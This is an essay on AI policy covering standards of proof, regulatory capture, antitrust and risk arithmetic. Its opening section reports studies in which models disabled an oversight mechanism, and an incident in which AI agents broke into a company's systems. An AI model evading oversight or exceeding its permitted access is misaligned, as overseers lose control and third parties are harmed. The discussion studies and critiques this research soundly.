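All six biases in the critics' account tend to make AI look safer than it is, but other pressures can make it look more dangerous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

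The ape research began with striking stories, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child and badly wanted the project to succeed. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

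Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some scheming experiments. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that models can do so, but without a proper comparison it is hard to tell whether they tend to scheme or were just following a forceful instruction. The press often sensationalizes such findings, which gives researchers another incentive to produce them. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

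Evidence from outside staged experiments has become much stronger since then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Controlled comparisons are still the best way to find out why models do such things and whether "scheming" is the right word.

Hiscott, who agrees with Casper and his co-authors, concedes that industry leaders might overstate the risks to gain more control over their own oversight. If the evidence can be wrong in either direction, a government can't assume that AI is more dangerous than published studies suggest. But it has good reason to require disclosure, because detailed records would expose exaggerated dangers as well as concealed ones.

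### Whether anyone is demanding proof

Casper and colleagues compare a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress with statements against acting on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but that is weak evidence that the people had similar motives or were equally wrong. None of the AI sceptics they quote asks for certainty. Critics of the requirement object to "too high" a standard, but they don't specify at what point a standard becomes too high.

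The critics warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single camp. These people disagree even about what the evidence shows. Lofgren said that AI discrimination was already hurting people, while Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said there wasn't "massive evidence" of it. Casado best fits the critics' description, because his test of marginal risk, taken literally, would delay a new reporting duty as well as a ban.

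The seventeen researchers fit this description less well, because they reserved their high standard for the heaviest rules. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the researchers' proposal also called for a registry and incident reporting, but object that it gave regulators no particular role in either. They also call its four milestones "unworkably vague" and say that a large public database of AI risks, the AI Risk Repository, had arguably already met the first. These were fair criticisms of the 2024 text. The researchers' later *Science* article cited the critique and backed mandatory disclosure, so the two groups now agree on much of what should happen first.

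Transformer suggests asking people who request more evidence what finding would make them support a rule, as a way to tell whether the request is an excuse for delay. It also warns that a legislature might need another 24 months to pass a law after a model reaches a dangerous capability. Summerfield and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every seven months. At that rate, by the time the law passed, models could handle tasks about eleven times as long as when the legislature began.

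## The case that exaggerated danger is the likelier route to capture

A legislature in a hurry to regulate AI may start from a draft that someone else has already written, often a leading developer. This worries people who think that exaggerating the danger helps incumbents. They expect companies to win control of the rules by asking for strict ones, so they see a demand for strong evidence as the public's protection against capture.

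Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he finds this pattern in reactions to the printing press, comic books and video games. Like Stigler, he expects well-organised firms, such as Google and Facebook, to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law about fraud, contracts and injury, which judges can apply to new cases. But many of his examples are fears that look silly today, so we can't use them to judge how often people were right to be afraid.

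### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known model of how a worthy cause can serve a private interest comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He found that many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them, and that people in the regulated industries sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules.

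Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet to help the politicians who backed these laws. The Baptists gave the politicians a respectable reason to offer voters, and the bootleggers gave them resources for the next election. Regulators were content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer.

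In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that neither moral appeals nor campaign money can get a regulation passed alone. Bootleggers, he wrote, care most about the details. They would support a ban on legal Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, which would lose them customers. Signs of their influence would therefore be in a rule's details, such as whether it prescribes particular equipment instead of setting a target, spares existing producers, or treats newcomers more strictly.

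His favourite case is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern US, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. He also describes the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land to protect the northern spotted owl. The campaign to protect the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81 percent from a year earlier. A company can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule restricts other suppliers more.

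The Baptists may still be right about the danger. The owls, for example, may well have needed the forest. Yandle's model explains why some rules attract enough support to pass, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Anyone who says that *exaggerated* danger leads to capture therefore has to show that the danger was exaggerated as well as that someone profited.

The model also applies to deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper, applies it to the first Trump administration and finds that the winning moral arguments can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. In AI, investors who would profit from lighter rules are among those making moral arguments about the need to stay ahead of China and the freedom of small start-ups.

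### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The most prominent person to make the charge in AI is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That October, replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups. In Yandle's terms, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger posing as a Baptist. Yandle had seen similar behavior from corn growers, who began citing global warming just as Congress was threatening their ethanol subsidy.

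Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He defended the company's support for California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it had no reason to hurt them.

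The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because a company like Anthropic could want many start-ups to buy access to its models and none to train rival ones. The exemption is a better answer, because the small start-ups Sacks said he was defending would pay nothing. A medium-sized rival would still be at some disadvantage. If complying with SB 53 cost $10 million a year, a company just over the threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, which then had revenue of about $7 billion a year, would pay about 0.14 percent.

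Most people in this quarrel had a stake in it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman defended the company after his venture capital firm had invested in it, and that Elon Musk, who ran the competing developer xAI, endorsed Sacks.

### Licences and open models

The accusation fits stricter proposals better than it fits SB 53. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that he predicted people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* later made that accusation, arguing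 that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and that limits on open models would hurt smaller firms.

The dispute resumed in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, and that Amodei wrote on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it consists of. In the same post, archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

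Exemptions can weaken over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold for frontier models will cover more and more ordinary models as the technology improves, until it reaches small firms that can't comply. This is a good objection to a threshold based only on computing power, but it applies less to SB 1047, which covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually have fallen outside the bill's scope.

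Exempting small companies from AI rules can't fully protect those that rely on open models. Ball notes that people who download an open model can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor how they use it. A law requiring every frontier developer to monitor misuse and keep safeguards in place would treat all developers alike on paper but make open releases nearly impossible. A start-up that had built its product on a free model would then have to buy access to a closed one, even if it were exempt itself.

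That is the closest AI equivalent of the scrubber rule. It could still be the right rule if the marginal risk of open models were large enough. Ball thought in 2025 that their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed that risk, but that this could change. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, but this doesn't specify what a developer would have to do before releasing one.

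Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but the public is better off with the rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about AI, where the cost of computing already keeps most companies from developing frontier models and a modest extra burden might matter more.

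### The request for an antitrust waiver

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. This became a problem for AI safety in 2026, when developers began to discuss slowing down together. In June, Felstead pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

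An agreement between AI companies to slow down can look like a safety measure to one person and a cartel to another. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If only one cuts its spending to $6 billion, it loses customers, but if both do, neither falls behind and each saves $4 billion. Their customers get improvements more slowly, and safety researchers get more time. The agreement benefits the companies whether or not the danger is real, so their enthusiasm for it is poor evidence of the danger.

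On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies. They argued that an agreement to slow down would give customers less for their money. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

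Officials were hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for regulation were seeking "barriers to entry", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious when they wanted an antitrust exemption too. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* summarises the administration's view in its title. Some critics of the administration also opposed the exemption, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

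Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. A slowdown among the leading companies protects them only if something else, such as a licence that outsiders can't get, holds back their competitors. Otherwise, companies outside the agreement can use the time to catch up. Trump, however, asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A strict rule could ruin the leading companies or protect them, but it can't easily do both, and the outcome depends on details that neither man discussed.

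It is also unclear how much the companies were asking for. Amodei's essay proposed a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before beginning.

Many lawyers seem to agree with Altman. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a proposed plan. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues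 that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. If so, the companies could show good faith by first submitting a specific plan for review. Refusing while pressing for a broad exemption would look much more like capture.

### Who pays for policy staff

A related complaint is about philanthropy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" in October 2025 and accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country, as Nolan reported. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

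Yandle's Baptists did not need a foundation to pay them, and a legislator should know who funds the people giving advice. But the funding shows only that a donor cares about the subject. To show capture, a critic would have to find a provision that a funded adviser promoted, that served the donor's investments, and that the public interest did not require. The foundation's grants to organisations that test AI models raise a separate problem about the independence of evidence.

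### Safety work as a substitute for law

Talk of safety can also serve companies by leading to weak rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers use technical safety work to steer governments away from binding law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how file-sharing programs helped people get around copyright. Some technology lets a company avoid existing laws. Synthetic data, for example, may fall outside privacy law because it is computer-generated rather than collected from people. Other technology helps a company influence future laws, and Yew and Judge put model evaluations in that group.

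They argue that developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary if-then commitments, but also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation and ask governments to help it mature. They add that more research makes the tests look more authoritative, so the voluntary system looks more adequate and a binding law less urgent. Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

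The two claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough for a company to use this year and still be a bad fit for a statute that will last ten. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish and follow a testing plan without specifying the tests, which is roughly what SB 53 does. Yew and Judge acknowledge that safety techniques may work as advertised. They document what companies asked for and how it could benefit them, but they don't show that this kind of argument led a particular government to drop a binding rule.

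One of their examples also complicates the claim that big companies want limits on open models, because some of these companies have used openness to seek lighter rules. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047.

### What the companies asked for

Sacks and Yew and Judge are both describing capture, but they should expect companies to behave differently. A few observations would help to tell which kind is happening:

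- A company that wants a barrier should lose interest in a rule once it exempts smaller rivals. A company that wants weak rules will be happy with any exemption that covers itself.
- Amendments are revealing. Someone building a barrier adds duties that newcomers will struggle to meet, or spares models already on the market. Someone who wants weak rules deletes duties and penalties, or replaces them with voluntary standards.
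- After the rule takes effect, a barrier should show up as fewer new developers and fewer open releases than in comparable places without it. Under weak rules, the leading companies would hardly change what they do.

The public record up to 2026 looks like this:

| Proposal | Support | Opposition or requests for changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; the AI Alliance wanted open-source exceptions |
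| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Trump administration | Anthropic |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI reportedly put legal pressure on supporters |
| Mandatory federal testing, 2026 | Anthropic | Sacks |
| Antitrust waiver, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI saw no need to wait for one; Ferguson was suspicious |

Most of the lobbying in 2024 was against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting SB 1047 as hard as they could, although the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. If the incumbents had thought the bill would protect them from competitors, more of them should have wanted it.

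Anthropic is harder to classify. It helped change SB 1047 and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei later said that the precise tests in the bill had seemed too rigid. That objection fits Yew and Judge's account better than Sacks's, since acting on it would have lightened Anthropic's own duties. The Decoder, which also reported the legal pressure from OpenAI, noted that Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53 openly in 2025. Anthropic presented the law as a choice between developing governance thoughtfully now and doing it "reactively tomorrow". In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), Amodei said he didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of"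 it.

A company that helps exempt its smallest rivals from a rule before supporting it does not look much like Yandle's bootlegger. Anthropic's position on China fits that role better. It has pressed for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips. These would directly hold back Chinese developers, who release some of the most popular open models. There is a serious national security argument for the limits, and Anthropic says it has given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The Baptist and the bootlegger would want the same limits, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support.

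Campaign money shows a similar pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, as Sacks's theory would predict. But the largest early sums came from the other side. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers.

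## How a standard of proof trades false alarms against missed dangers

How much evidence a legislature should require before passing a rule depends on what the public loses from false alarms, which restrict something harmless, and from missed dangers, which leave something harmful unrestricted. Unless its evidence improves, a government can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other.

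### The action threshold

Suppose a government faces 100 suspected dangers. Ten of them are real, but it can't tell which. If it regulates all 100, it adopts 90 needless rules. If it waits for more proof and regulates none, it misses ten real dangers. Regulating them all is better if a missed danger does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rule.

To put this generally, let *p* be the probability that a danger is real and *C* the cost of a needless rule. Let *H* be the net loss from having no rule when the danger is real, which is the harm minus what the rule would have cost. Acting wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, and failing to act loses *H* with probability *p*. Acting is therefore better when

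*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For example, a rule might cost $1 billion whether or not the danger is real. If it would prevent $3 billion of harm, *H* is $2 billion and the threshold is 1/3, so the government should act if it thinks the danger is at least that likely. If it would prevent $1 trillion of harm, *H* is $999 billion and the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

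By this reasoning, a regulator has no particular reason to adopt the familiar legal standards. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if *C* and *H* are equal, and a demand for 95 percent certainty makes sense only if a needless rule does 19 times as much harm as a missed danger. Kaplow (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about courts in *Burden of Proof*, arguing that the best standard balances the harm that liability deters against the useful conduct it discourages, and that this balancing has almost nothing to do with the reasoning behind the traditional standards.

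A low threshold also means that most justified rules will look mistaken afterwards. If a government rightly acts on dangers that each have a 0.1 percent chance of being real, about 999 of every 1,000 will turn out to be false alarms. So we can't conclude from the number of past false alarms alone that regulators were too cautious. We would also need to know how much harm came from acting on false alarms and how much came from missing real dangers.

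These thresholds apply only to a rule that prevents all of the harm, and Lofgren and Newsom both doubted that SB 1047 would. If a rule prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm *D*, the threshold becomes *C*/(*eD*). A $1 billion rule that prevents a tenth of a trillion-dollar harm has a threshold of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. For the $3 billion harm, the threshold is 67 percent if the same rule is half effective. If it is only a quarter effective, it is never worth adopting, because it saves at most $750 million, less than its cost. If a rule makes the harm worse, say by moving development to less careful companies, no amount of evidence about the danger can justify it.

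### When it pays to wait

A government can also wait a year and decide then. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion, which nobody can recover if the government later repeals it, and there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. If it is, it will do $5 billion of harm this year and $45 billion next year, and the rule would prevent whatever harm is still to come.

Acting now costs $10 billion. Never acting carries a 30 percent chance of $50 billion in harm, or $15 billion on average, so acting now is better. But suppose the government will know by next year whether the danger is real. If it waits, there is a 30 percent chance that the public suffers $5 billion of harm and then pays $10 billion for the rule, and a 70 percent chance that it pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs $4.5 billion on average, less than half the cost of acting now.

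The advantage disappears if the government learns nothing during the year. It will then adopt the rule next year for the same reasons it had this year, at an average total cost of $11.5 billion. Waiting is also worse if the harm becomes irreversible in the meantime. If copies of a dangerous model spread so widely within the year that the rule can no longer prevent any of the $50 billion in harm, waiting costs $15 billion on average.

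People who favour waiting can point out that a year's delay can be worthwhile even if it isn't certain to settle the matter. In this example, even a one in four chance of a clear answer lowers the average cost of waiting to $9.75 billion, slightly less than the cost of acting now. But the government needs a realistic way to get an answer. If it would otherwise learn nothing, a disclosure rule that guaranteed a clear answer would be worth up to $5.5 billion.

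*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a related point about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business, whereas it could learn something from a small trial without fully committing. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that this way of valuing delay applies only when the downside is limited. A government that waits too long could face a catastrophe rather than the loss of some profit, as a company would.

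A climate-policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) has the same structure. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour acting early.

AI complicates this trade-off because people learn about it partly by building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature. More powerful models had not caused significant harm by 2026, and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper still favours speed limits that adapt over time, because holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous.

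A developer might also argue for postponing safety research until there are stronger models to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that waiting can be worthwhile, but only if the later research is more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. The benefit must also outweigh the protection lost in the meantime and the risk people face while the research is under way.

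### Reassurance from an interested source

While a government waits, it may get its information from a company that wants to sell the product. Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A safety test gives a reassuring result 90 percent of the time if the model is safe and 30 percent of the time if it is dangerous.

In the first case, the company runs the test once and publishes whatever it finds. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe, and 720 of those pass. The other 200 are dangerous, and 60 of those pass. So 60 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous, and a pass should lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

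If the company can instead try up to five versions of the test, stop at the first reassuring result and publish only that one, practically all of the 800 safe models will get a reassuring result. But so will about 166 of the 200 dangerous ones, because the chance of five alarming results in a row is only 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. The regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous should therefore fall only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. If it acts above 10 percent, it should hold off in the first case and act in the second, even though the published result is the same in both.

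The example treats the five results as independent. In practice, different tests of the same model tend to agree, so extra attempts would help the company less than they do in the example.

Most of the damage comes from the regulator not knowing how many tests the company ran. If it knew that the company had run only one, it could infer from the company's silence that the result was bad. If it knew that the reassuring result came on the fifth attempt, after four alarming ones, it should be more than 99 percent sure that the model was dangerous. So a company that hides its failures also needs to hide how many tests it ran. The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who tries many scenarios and publishes only the one in which a model misbehaved.

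### What a clean record shows

People also find it reassuring that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for judging a record like this. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 percent.

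The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent makes *p* about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The shortcut works for *n* above 30. For the nine flights Challenger completed before it was lost, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 28 percent on the chance of loss per flight.

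A clean record is much better evidence against a large risk than against a small one. If companies had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, that record would refute an estimate of a 50 percent risk per release. But if the risk were 0.1 percent, there would be a 94 percent chance of seeing 60 clean releases anyway. It would take about 3,000 clean releases to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no higher than 0.1 percent.

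Counting conversations instead of releases gives a much larger sample, but this helps less than it seems to. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the rate at three per billion, which would still allow about three catastrophes in the next billion. The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike. That is more or less true of a repeated surgical operation, but developers release new models because the new models can do things the old ones couldn't.

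The upper limit isn't a best guess, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions, in order to be conservative, can lead to mistakes. A regulator who put 3/*n* into the action threshold as if it were the probability of disaster would regulate almost anything new. A better approach would be to combine the clean record with whatever else the regulator knows about the risk.

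### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments that find no significant effect are easy to misread in the same way. The best example in AI is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory biology. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

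From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. These precautions left little room for the kind of selection in the five-test example.

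Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

These numbers are evidence against a dramatic effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a gain of that size is far outside the interval. But the data are compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

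The non-significant result is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator initially thought the models were equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. A non-significant result would occur 64 percent of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if they had no effect. If the regulator learned only that the result was not significant, it should lower the probability it assigns to a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

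The usual significance test has a built-in standard of proof. In this trial it limited the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent but left a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling. That may suit a scientist who wants to avoid publishing mistakes, but a regulator may care more about missing a danger. Grandjean (2005) finds a similar imbalance in toxicology, which tends to penalise false positives more than false negatives because it emphasises confirmatory evidence.

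To show that a model is safe enough, someone has to decide how much added risk would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial is reassuring about the models it tested if a regulator would tolerate a gain of up to 10 percentage points on these tasks, but it is inconclusive if the limit is 2 points.

Other results in the study suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

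The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 had a workable plan for their final attempt, and 12 succeeded. Those without a workable plan had often received bad advice from the models. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, which makes lack of hands-on skill seem a smaller barrier than it first did. The 2026 models no longer made several of the earlier models' mistakes.

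Results from tests on a computer are much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as beginners with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. The two studies don't contradict each other, since knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work, but citing only one of them will give a regulator a very misleading idea of the risk.

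### Invented probabilities

All of this arithmetic requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can calibrate one for an AI catastrophe. An official could also choose whatever probability justifies the rule they already want.

The objection is weaker when the threshold is far from the disputed estimates, because a regulator needs to know only which side of the threshold the probability is on. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters, so both groups would support a rule with a threshold of 0.1 percent but would disagree if it were 1 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can exclude a probability of one in a million. If they are right, a regulator can't be sure that the probability is above even 0.1 percent.

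People who refuse to name a probability still imply one when they accept or reject a rule. Someone who rejects a $1 billion rule that would reliably prevent a trillion-dollar harm is acting as if the chance of that harm were below 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they object on grounds of liberty, but this amounts to saying that the rule costs more than $1 billion, and they would then need to explain how much more.

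A government can also act on the evidence it has before anyone has worked out a precise probability. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that officials might change safety standards when interim tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, without waiting for the final results. This is sensible if the change is cheap and easy to undo. For an expensive rule, officials should at least publish their estimates of the danger, the cost and the rule's effectiveness, so that critics can see which estimate the decision depends on.

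### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious dangers before the science is certain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the version found in international law to the existential threat from AI. The best-known criticism, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is of a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

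Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from people who might die without them. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown but may lead a country to burn more coal. Delaying an AI model can also do harm, since the model might have helped find a new medicine or a security flaw in a hospital's software.

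He thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, for example, and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. Interested parties can exploit this. He mentions European farmers who invoked precaution against American competitors that relied more on genetically modified crops, which is roughly what Yandle would have predicted.

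This is a strong argument against letting precaution override all other considerations, but not an argument for waiting for proof. Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He writes that private groups sometimes demand unambiguous evidence of harm, "which no rational society requires", and that the weak version is a useful answer to them.

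The strong version can be defended as a rule about who must supply the evidence. Sachs, who writes about chemicals, asks who should bear the burden of proof on whether products that may pose serious risks should be allowed on the market. A developer that has to show a model is safe enough can release it after doing so, so the principle doesn't forbid every option. But the delay is still a drawback, and as Sunstein points out, the rule's effect depends on what the developer has to show. A developer can't prove that no harm will occur, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

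Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Doctors reason similarly. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

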